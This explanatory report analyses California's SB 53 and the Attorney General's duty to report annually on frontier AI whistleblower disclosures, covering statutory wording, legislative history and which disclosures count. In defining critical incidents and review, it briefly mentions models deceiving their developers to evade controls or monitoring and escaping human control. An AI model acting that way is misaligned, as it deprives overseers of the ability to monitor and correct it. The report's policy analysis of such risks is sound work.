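# California's Annual Report on Frontier AI Whistleblower Disclosures

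## What the law requires the Attorney General to report

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report on what certain employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, have told the office about catastrophic dangers and legal violations at their employers. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Attorney General is the state's chief legal officer and heads its Department of Justice. The statute uses the word "report" for both the Attorney General's document and what an employee tells the authorities, so this section calls the first the annual report and the second a disclosure.

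The public will rarely see a disclosure itself. SB 53 exempts disclosures from the California Public Records Act, the state's open-records law, so the annual report is the only regular account of them. SB 53 is largely meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why lawmakers need it. Regulating AI early risks entrenching bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and gives state agencies some means of checking. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

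### What SB 53 makes developers do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

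Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

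A large frontier developer must publish on its website a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also follow the framework, and this duty widened the range of conduct that employees can report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had pointed out a few months earlier that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Such a release now violates SB 53 if the policy is part of a large frontier developer's published framework.

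Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report covers basics such as the release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's emergency-management agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

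Frontier developers must tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), resulting in death or bodily injury;
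- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Finally, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. These prohibitions don't apply to statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

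Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and depend on its severity. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

A new Chapter 5.1 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who make these disclosures. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one, and the employee can sue over a violation. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are a small part of any company's staff, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed this narrow scope to late amendments.

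### The text of section 22757.14(d)

Subdivision (d) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the annual report in three sentences. They specify when reporting starts, what the report covers, what it must leave out and who its two recipients are.

The Attorney General must produce the report "beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter." Subdivision (a) of the same section instead requires the Department of Technology's own yearly assessment "on or before" that date. Because the wording differs, a lawyer could argue that the Attorney General's duty only begins on January 1, and that a report in March would still be on time.

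The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about disclosures, but SB 53 defines neither adjective. Aggregation presumably means totals across several disclosures rather than an account of each, though the word has little meaning in a year with one disclosure. Anonymization plainly protects the employee, but it is less clear whether it protects the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) first described summaries that would reveal neither the reporting person nor the developer concerned. The enacted section contains no express rule about naming developers, so their protection now depends on how the Attorney General reads "anonymized."

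The information must concern "reports from covered employees made pursuant to Chapter 5.1." Under that chapter, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency chapter. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where a company has broken no law. A disclosure about a lawful but dangerous practice may therefore have no public result beyond its inclusion in the annual report.

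Chapter 5.1 protects employees who make disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. The Attorney General can describe only the disclosures that reach the office, although the phrase "made pursuant to Chapter 5.1" could, read alone, cover all of these. SB 53 does not require companies or federal agencies to forward what they receive, so if an employee alerts a manager and the manager fixes the fault, the annual report will not include it. The report also may not include disclosures from employees outside the covered group, because it is about Chapter 5.1 and those employees report violations under an older statute, Labor Code section 1102.5.

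Each report covers disclosures "reviewed by the Attorney General since the preceding report," so a disclosure belongs in the first report after its review, regardless of when the employee made it. If someone contacts the office in November 2026 and staff review the disclosure the following February, it belongs in the second annual report, due in January 2028. The first report has no predecessor, so its natural starting point is the day SB 53 took effect.

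The report leaves out any disclosure that nobody reviews, and SB 53 does not require a review. By contrast, OES "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit and "may review" those from the public. SB 53 has no matching provision for the Attorney General and does not define "reviewed", so the word could mean a quick reading or a finished investigation. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Under the law that governs the hotline, the office refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. A call referred after a first look might or might not count as reviewed.

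The second sentence of subdivision (d) forbids the Attorney General to include anything that would compromise any of the following:

- a frontier developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity
- the confidentiality of a covered employee
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

The report must also leave out anything that federal or state law prohibits disclosing. These exclusions apply regardless of the public's interest in knowing, and the Attorney General does not have to say that something is missing. Developers that redact their own published documents must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full version for five years. No such rule covers the annual report, so readers may be unable to tell a year with few disclosures from a year in which the office withheld most of the detail.

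The last sentence requires the Attorney General to transmit the report to the Governor and to the Legislature, under section 9795 of the Government Code, the general provision on agencies' reports to lawmakers. Subdivision (d) requires the Attorney General to "produce" and "transmit" the report, but not to publish it or post it on a website. Summaries of the law often go further. The National Law Review, for instance, describes the Attorney General as "releasing" annual reports from 2027. The public should still be able to obtain the report, because the Public Records Act exemption in SB 53 covers employees' disclosures, incident reports and the companies' internal-use assessments, but not the annual report.

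### What the Legislature left unset

SB 53 sets no format, categories or minimum content for the annual report. The Attorney General need not separate alleged dangers from alleged violations, state how many disclosures the office received as well as how many it reviewed, or explain the outcomes. The bill is much more specific elsewhere. A consortium planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, must include seven specified elements in its report to the Legislature, from a cost analysis to a process for choosing users. The Department of Technology must weigh five listed considerations before it recommends changes to the bill's definitions.

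A one-page letter with a single total would arguably comply, as would a long analysis of recurring problems that kept within the exclusions. Much of the report's value to lawmakers will therefore depend on the office's own choices, and the first report is likely to set the pattern. The duty has no exception for years in which the office reviews nothing, so the Attorney General should still file a report in those years.

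### The parallel report from the Office of Emergency Services

OES must also produce a yearly report beginning January 1, 2027. Section 22757.13(g), which is worded almost identically to the Attorney General's requirement, directs OES to send the Legislature and the Governor anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its preceding report. The two lists of exclusions match, except that only the Attorney General's mentions the confidentiality of a covered employee. The difference makes sense because incident reports usually come from companies, while disclosures come from people who may lose their jobs.

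The incident report draws on reports that developers are legally required to make, while the whistleblower report draws on voluntary disclosures. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. A low incident count should mean either that little happened or that companies broke the law by not reporting, but a low disclosure count could also mean that employees were afraid or did not know they could come forward.

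A disclosure can concern something that OES will never count. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The test for a disclosure is danger, so a covered employee with reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk in a near miss can take it to the Attorney General before anyone is hurt. The two agencies do not have to reconcile their figures, and both sets are anonymous, so an outside reader could not tell whether an employee's disclosure and a company's incident report described the same event.

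### How the duty came about

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Wiener bill, and asked a group of experts for a framework with a firmer empirical basis. The result was the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 17, 2025. In its discussion of whistleblowers, Bommasani and colleagues considered whether protections should extend to contractors and whether they should cover good-faith warnings about conduct that is risky but legal. They did not propose a yearly tally of disclosures there. They raised the idea of aggregated public information in their chapter on adverse event reporting, where regulators collect accounts of harm from medicines, aircraft and the like. They argued that pooled incident data helps a government learn about unexpected risks and judge whether regulation is worth its cost.

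SB 53 had already passed the Senate 37–0 in May 2025, in a version that dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. On July 9, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments based on the experts' recommendations, including safety documents that companies would have to publish and incident reports that would go to the Attorney General.

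A week later, on July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that only the Attorney General would see the incident reports, so other decision-makers might overlook serious risks. With Wiener's agreement, it added a requirement that the Attorney General publish an anonymized and aggregated summary of all incident and whistleblower reports each year. The committee supported the change by quoting the experts' passage on adverse events. That reasoning fits incidents well but fits whistleblower disclosures less well, because disclosures are voluntary, few and often based on one person's judgment. The committee did not discuss this difference.

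According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill again on September 2 and September 5. The floor analysis of the earlier text, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still described the Attorney General as publishing both summaries. It also reported that the Department of Justice expected the whole bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff positions and outside consultants. The department said it could carry out the bill only with new funding.

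Three days later the drafters split the work, assigning incident reports and the summary of them to OES and leaving employee disclosures with the Attorney General. The department's estimate therefore probably overstates the cost of the remaining task. The July and early September analyses referred to publishing the report, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), dated September 11, described a report that the Attorney General would submit to the Legislature and the Governor. The same analysis listed changes made to meet opponents' concerns: the drafters had removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At that day's hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener said that the Attorney General would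 also lose the power to issue regulations, and that the Department of Technology would recommend changes to lawmakers instead. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 29–8 the next day.

### Due date and status

California keeps a public register of the reports its agencies must submit. Its entry for this report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date, which settles the ambiguity in "beginning," at least for administrative purposes. The entry lists the Governor and the Legislature as recipients and the report as due every year, with no end date. The register also has columns for a filing date, a title and a web address, so anyone can check whether the Attorney General has filed. Those columns were blank in August 2026, and no annual report had appeared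 by early December. SB 53 sets no penalty for filing late.

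## Deciding which disclosures count

The totals in the first annual report will depend on how the Attorney General reads a few phrases in SB 53. A disclosure counts only if a covered employee made it, it concerned a subject listed in Chapter 5.1, it went to a suitable recipient, and the Attorney General has reviewed it. What counts as a review depends mostly on how the office handles disclosures. The other three conditions depend on the statute's wording, and each can be read narrowly or broadly. SB 53 doesn't authorize the Attorney General to settle their meaning by regulation, so the annual report may offer the first official interpretation.

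Section 5(b) of the act favors the broad readings because it calls for a liberal construction that serves the act's purposes. One of those purposes is to gather evidence, as the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others noted. Including a disclosure in an anonymized total also costs a company far less than a lawsuit would. But a liberal construction can't restore the several words that the drafters removed in September 2025.

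### Who made the disclosure

Labor Code section 1107 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The narrowest reading that the Institute for Law & AI considers covers only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. The broadest could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, because anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights. The institute thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, and that a court may have to decide.

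The argument about information security rests on a difference between two definitions. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" once in the Business and Professions Code, for the reports that developers must send to OES, and again in the Labor Code, for whistleblowers. The Labor Code version is wider in two respects:

| | Incidents developers must report | Incidents that define a covered employee |
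|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Also if damage to, or loss of, property results |
| Models concerned | Frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size |

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to empty bank accounts, causing $20 million in losses but no injuries. The developer would not have to report the theft itself to OES, but the theft would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code. The engineers who guard the weights are therefore responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. An employee's lawyer might also argue that the weights are themselves property, so any theft of them is a loss of property. The Labor Code chapter does not define property, though the Business and Professions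 Code chapter defines it to include intangible property.

The broad reading fits the text better, since the definition depends on an employee's responsibilities and doesn't mention a team or job title. But it has a limit, because every employee has some duty to protect passwords, and if that were enough, the word "responsible" would exclude nobody. A workable test would be whether preventing or handling such incidents is part of the person's job.

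Even on the broad reading, the definition of a covered employee depends on responsibility for incidents, but SB 53 imposes many duties that have little to do with incidents. A lawyer who checks the company's transparency reports may be the first to notice a false statement in one and still not be a covered employee.

The employer must also qualify, because Chapter 5.1 applies only to frontier developers. In January 2026, the institute knew of only two publicly confirmed ones, OpenAI and xAI. Companies rarely publish exact computing totals, so the Attorney General might have to ask a company whether it has crossed the threshold, and asking could alert it that someone has come forward. The institute also notes that the Labor Code governs only employment under California law, which would exclude many staff in a company's London or New York office.

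#### Employees outside the definition

Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees who aren't covered and who report violations of SB 53 itself. A software engineer or a publicist can therefore tell the Attorney General that a company has broken its published framework, but section 1102.5 doesn't protect them if they report a danger that is lawful.

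Because these disclosures stay out of the annual report, the Attorney General could open an investigation based on a publicist's disclosure without adding to the total. The definition also affects confidentiality. SB 53 exempts a covered employee's disclosure from the Public Records Act, so anyone else must rely on other exemptions and on the hotline's rules. According to a September summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), those rules require the office to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review.

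#### Contractors and outside evaluators

An earlier version of the bill covered more people. In July 2025, it protected employees and contractors of large developers, as well as outside organizations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk and those organizations' staff, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee noted in September that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost protection after the drafters removed contractors. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a developer can now use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator.

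Some people whom a company calls contractors may still count as employees. The institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue this in court. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, refers to the state's "expansive definitions" of "employee". The September change makes it hard to interpret the law as covering contractors as a class, but an individual could still show that the label on their contract is wrong. The Attorney General would need to know a good deal about their working arrangements to reach that conclusion.

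#### Former employees

SB 53 does not specify whether it covers people who have left their company. This matters because some of the best-known insiders spoke out after resigning. William Saunders, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, left in February 2024 and testified before a Senate committee that September.

The case for leaving such people out is that the definition uses the word "employee" without qualification, while other drafters have explicitly listed whom they cover. For example, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers current and former employees as well as independent contractors (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

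The case for counting disclosures by former employees rests on SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI staff stood to lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The ban would do little against such agreements if it stopped applying on the employee's last day. This argument is stronger than the case against counting these disclosures, at least for someone who held a covered job when they learned of the problem. If a person contacts the Attorney General while employed and resigns before the review, the disclosure counts because a covered employee made it.

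### What the disclosure was about

A disclosure can qualify if it concerns either a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter. The two grounds have very different thresholds.

#### Danger from a catastrophic risk

The casualty threshold requires a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, though commentators often describe it as 50 deaths. The institute calls the figure unprecedented among comparable laws and contrasts it with New York's whistleblower statute, which covers significant harm to even one person.

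The threshold concerns potential harm, so a covered employee may disclose a danger before anyone is hurt. The employee may also disclose a violation that endangers nobody. Winshell reported in the San Francisco Public Press that employees are protected only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. That merges two parts of the law. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may disclose.

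The legal standard is reasonable cause to believe, which is lower than proof, so a warning that later proves mistaken still belongs in the annual report if the employee had good grounds for it at the time. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Even under the lower standard, an employee who can't tell whether a flaw threatens 30 people or 300 can't be sure of protection, and the institute expects that uncertainty to discourage some from coming forward.

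All of the harm must also arise from "a single incident." The institute gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, with no one event crossing the threshold. "Incident" could mean one event, or more broadly a series of events with a common cause, such as one hacking campaign against a dozen hospitals. The bill's history supports the narrower reading. In July the bill covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and had a threshold of 100 people. The enacted law halves the threshold but omits "scheme, or course of conduct," which would have covered the hospital campaign. The release of a pathogen that killed people over several months would presumably count as one incident on either reading.

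A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs with the model's help doesn't qualify, whatever its scale. The July text had included models that "assist in a cyberattack." The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could already get elsewhere in much the same form. However, the Labor Code refers to foundation models, so a danger from a frontier developer's smaller model can qualify even if that model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

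#### Violations of SB 53

The test for a violation has no casualty threshold and, for most duties, doesn't require the lapse to be serious. Chapter 5.1 covers an employee who points out that a transparency report omits the languages a model supports, which SB 53 requires it to include, but not a covered employee who warns of a flaw that could kill 40 people but breaks no law. The narrow reading would leave out clerical lapses like the missing languages, which trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce also wanted to keep out of enforcement. The text supports that limit only in requiring that a false statement be "materially" false or misleading. The better course is to count every alleged violation.

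Many disclosures that don't show a catastrophic risk can still qualify as reports of a violation. If a company skips a test that its framework promises before release, an employee can disclose the breach without estimating any deaths. The same is true when model weights are stolen. The Labor Code's wider definition makes the security staff covered employees, but it doesn't make the theft itself a reportable subject. Their disclosure qualifies if the theft creates a catastrophic risk, or if the company has neglected security practices set out in its framework or misled the public about them.

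Read literally, SB 53 leaves complaints solely about retaliation out of the annual report, even though they would help lawmakers judge whether employees feel safe enough to come forward. To count, a disclosure must be about a violation of Chapter 25.1, the transparency chapter, but the ban on retaliation is in Chapter 5.1 of the Labor Code. An employee who tells the Attorney General only that the company fired a colleague for speaking up has reported a breach of the Labor Code, which section 1102.5 covers.

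### To whom the employee made it

Chapter 5.1 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues, but the annual report covers only those that the Attorney General has reviewed. A narrow reading includes only disclosures that employees made directly to the Attorney General, while a broad reading also includes those made to another recipient the chapter covers that later reached the Attorney General.

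Under either reading, a disclosure that stays inside the company or with a federal agency does not count. The readings differ only on disclosures that arrive indirectly, such as those a federal agency forwards or investigators find in a company's records.

The choice of words gives some support to the narrow reading. In Chapter 5.1, the noun "reports" appears only in the sentence that lets covered employees use the Attorney General's hotline, while the rules for a company's internal channel refer to "disclosures." The committee's September analysis also described the Public Records Act exemption as covering "whistleblower reports made to the AG."

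The evidence favors the broad reading. The sentence that creates the annual report does not specify who must receive the disclosures. By contrast, the Public Records Act exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" (OES), but refers to covered employees' reports without saying who received them. SB 53 also allows both the Attorney General and OES to pass covered employees' reports to other state agencies and the federal government, so the drafters expected disclosures to move between offices. The September analysis does not rule out the broad reading, because a later page describes the annual summary as covering "all whistleblower reports." The text requires only that the Attorney General review a disclosure, and a forwarded disclosure can meet that requirement.

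OES isn't on the list of protected recipients. A covered employee who tells only OES about a violation has protection under section 1102.5, but the disclosure probably isn't "made pursuant to Chapter 5.1" and so would not count. Luskin also questions whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority," and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. "Attorney General" most naturally means California's, since the list mentions federal authorities separately. The uncertainty about Congress could deprive an employee of protection but barely affects the count, because a disclosure to Congress would still have to reach the state government.

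### The dispute over the September amendments

Winshell traced the narrow scope to the September amendments and reported that early drafts would have let any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer qualify. When he asked Wiener to explain the amendments, the senator said he couldn't recall the details. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrower scope "concerning." Winshell also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard.

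Supporters of the change had two main arguments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He said companies were also worried about their trade secrets. The institute, though critical of the narrow scope overall, gives the other argument, which is that people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be best placed to judge a risk, so their disclosures should be better informed.

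The European Union's experience weakens the first argument. Its whistleblowing directive protects suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and evaluation providers, among others. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, this wider scope has not produced an overwhelming number of reports, and companies have been satisfied with the expanded internal channels. The initiative campaigns for stronger protections, and its evidence comes from European companies in general, whose secrets may be less valuable than an AI developer's. Still, Gandhi gave no evidence of abuse to support the fear.

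The argument about better information is persuasive for warnings of catastrophe, because someone outside the safety team would struggle to estimate whether a model could help build a weapon. It is much less persuasive for violations, because almost anyone at a company might know that a public statement is false or that managers skipped a required test. Outside evaluators can also be as expert as the company's own safety staff, and as Ganz and Koch observe, they don't face the same conflicts of interest. The amendments therefore removed some well-informed sources along with the poorly informed ones.

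### Ten invented disclosures

Suppose, for example, that ten people at large frontier developers in California raise concerns during one reporting period, and that the Attorney General reviews every disclosure that reaches the office. Under the narrow reading, only disclosures that current members of a catastrophic-risk team make directly to the Attorney General count, and each event is a separate incident. The broad reading uses the wider interpretation of every disputed point.

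| | Invented disclosure | Narrow | Broad | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A catastrophic-risk researcher tells the Attorney General that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Meets every test |
| 2 | Another member of the team tells the Attorney General that the company skipped a test its framework requires | Yes | Yes | Meets every test |
| 3 | A security engineer tells the Attorney General that the company ignores the framework's rules for protecting weights | No | Yes | Whether security staff are covered |
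| 4 | A catastrophic-risk researcher warns the Attorney General that a model acting alone could attack a dozen hospitals, with up to 20 deaths at each | No | Yes | Whether the attacks are one incident |
| 5 | A safety researcher resigns, then tells the Attorney General about a false statement in a transparency report | No | Yes | Whether former employees count |
| 6 | A full-time red-teamer on a two-year contract tells the Attorney General that the company hid a critical safety incident | No | Yes | Whether the contractor is legally an employee |
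| 7 | A safety researcher tells a federal agency about a breach of the framework, and the agency forwards the disclosure to the Attorney General | No | Yes | Whether an indirect disclosure counts |
| 8 | A safety researcher tells only her manager about a breach of the framework | No | No | The Attorney General never sees it |
| 9 | A publicist tells the Attorney General that the company lied about its safety testing | No | No | The publicist is not a covered employee |
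| 10 | A catastrophic-risk researcher tells the Attorney General about a lawful flaw that could kill 30 people | No | No | Below the threshold, with no violation |

The narrow reading gives a total of two and the broad reading a total of seven. This gap isn't an estimate of how far real totals would diverge, because most of the ten disclosures are deliberately borderline. But the choice of reading could affect the total more than any change in how companies behave. If the office used the narrow reading one year and the broad one the next, the total for the same ten disclosures would rise from two to seven.

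Of the five disputed cases, the text supports counting the security engineer and the forwarded disclosure, and the ban on restrictive contracts supports counting the former employee. The hospital warning probably fails because the drafters deleted the words that would have covered a series of attacks. The red-teamer's case depends on facts about the contract that the office may not have. On this reading, the best total is five, or six if the red-teamer turns out to be an employee.

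## Receiving and reviewing disclosures, and how many to expect

A disclosure that meets every other test still counts only once the Attorney General has reviewed it, so the total also depends on how the office takes calls, checks them and decides that a review is complete. For example, in March 2027 a researcher who tests models for biological risks at a large frontier developer might call the Attorney General anonymously and say that the company released a model after skipping a test its frontier AI framework requires.

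### The hotline

The researcher would probably call the state's general whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the Attorney General's office to maintain the line for people with information about possible violations of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The number is 1-800-952-5225, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' notice on whistleblowers' rights.

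Section 1102.7 doesn't specify who answers the whistleblower hotline or what training they need. The hotline serves every industry, so the person who answers may never have heard of a frontier AI framework. The section also covers only violations, while SB 53 lets covered employees use the hotline to warn of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Staff who follow the older rules could turn away a caller with such a warning.

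The office must refer each call to the appropriate authority. The researcher's call should go to colleagues in the same department, since only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. There is no obvious place to refer a call about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. If the office sent the call to another agency without assessing it, that agency would review it, and the disclosure could be left out of the annual report.

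The hotline's confidentiality rule, which also binds an agency that receives a referral, applies only "during the initial review." Section 1102.7 doesn't specify when that review ends or what protection follows. The rule also covers only the hotline, so it may not protect a disclosure sent by letter or email.

SB 53 fills part of this gap, since its exemption from the Public Records Act has no time limit. But before the Attorney General and OES pass a disclosure to other agencies, the Legislature or the Governor, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list omits the employee's confidentiality, although the annual report must leave out information that would compromise it. The office could correct this itself by removing identifying details before it forwards anything and, where possible, asking the employee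 first.

Under section 1102.7, a call or a referral cannot by itself start a statute of limitations period. This helps investigators because an early warning doesn't shorten the time to file a lawsuit.

### A dedicated channel and staff

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), the institute's comments on a draft of the state's expert report, recommended a designated government hotline or office for AI disclosures. It argued that companies would also benefit, because they could trust the government to handle sensitive information securely and keep trade secrets from competitors. SB 53 relies on the existing hotline instead.

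As of early December 2026, the Attorney General had no known form, web page or phone line specifically for frontier AI disclosures. Other state websites direct people to OES. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists only the OES channel under "Other TFAIA reporting," and Cal OES lists only critical safety incidents and companies' summaries of risk from internal use as submissions. A safety researcher looking for where to report could easily end up at OES, which isn't a protected recipient under Chapter 5.1.

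California already has a better model in the State Bar's *Whistleblower and Whistleblower Retaliation Complaints* page. The page offers a form, and emails to the address it gives go straight to the Department of Justice. The form asks when the activity occurred, when the person discovered it, where an investigator could find evidence, and whether any controls existed and how someone got around them. The question about controls would suit SB 53 particularly well, because a frontier AI framework is largely a set of controls.

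According to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026), the Governor proposed eight permanent positions for the department and $2.2 million for fiscal year 2026–27, then about $2.1 million a year, to review whistleblower complaints, produce the annual report and enforce the act. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) separately listed two positions and $618,000 for OES to handle incident reports and risk summaries. The department's request stayed at eight positions even though OES had taken over part of the work.

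In late May, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) proposed approving the request in full, as did the Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*. Both documents preceded the final budget. The department had said it couldn't absorb the cost, and the fiscal year didn't begin until July 1, 2026, six months after covered employees gained their new protections. Disclosures from the first half of 2026 may therefore have waited for review.

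### Checking that an anonymous caller is covered

The office has to decide whether the researcher is a covered employee without asking her company who she is. The definition depends on a person's responsibilities, so the most useful question to ask her is what her job requires her to do about the theft of model weights, loss of control and the other critical safety incidents. She can answer without giving her title or naming her team.

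SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, which gives the reviewer another way to check whether the researcher is covered. A company can either display a notice in every workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. If the researcher's company sends individual notices only to covered staff, receiving one shows that the company considers her covered. A posted notice doesn't show this, because everyone in the workplace can read it. The reviewer should ask whether she received an individual notice but not request a copy, which might carry her name or a hidden mark.

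She could also name the test that the company skipped and describe the results it recorded. The reviewer could compare her account with the published framework and transparency report. This would show that she has inside knowledge, but an engineer with access to the same files could pass the check without being responsible for any of the risks. A lawyer could provide stronger evidence by examining her contract and job description, then confirming to the Attorney General what her responsibilities are without naming her. Hiring a lawyer would cost her money, so the office shouldn't require it.

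Some callers will hang up before answering enough questions to establish their status. The office could classify each caller's status as confirmed, probable or unknown, and count only the first two. It could also give each caller a case number and a password for calling back with more information. This would help staff tell whether a second call came from the same person or a colleague.

### The expertise a review needs

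The researcher's allegation is fairly easy to assess. A lawyer or analyst can compare the test the framework requires with the company's published summary of its assessments, though proving that the test never took place would require internal records.

Other allegations need specialists. If an employee says that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, the reviewer must understand the biology and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The reviewer must also judge whether the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, because SB 53 excludes such information. An allegation that a company neglects the security of its model weights needs a security engineer. If an employee alleges that a model deceived its developer, someone must study the logs and decide whether the model was evading controls or made a mistake.

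In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these systems without inside information. In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the department planned to hire attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries for its Consumer Protection Section, and to pay outside consultants.

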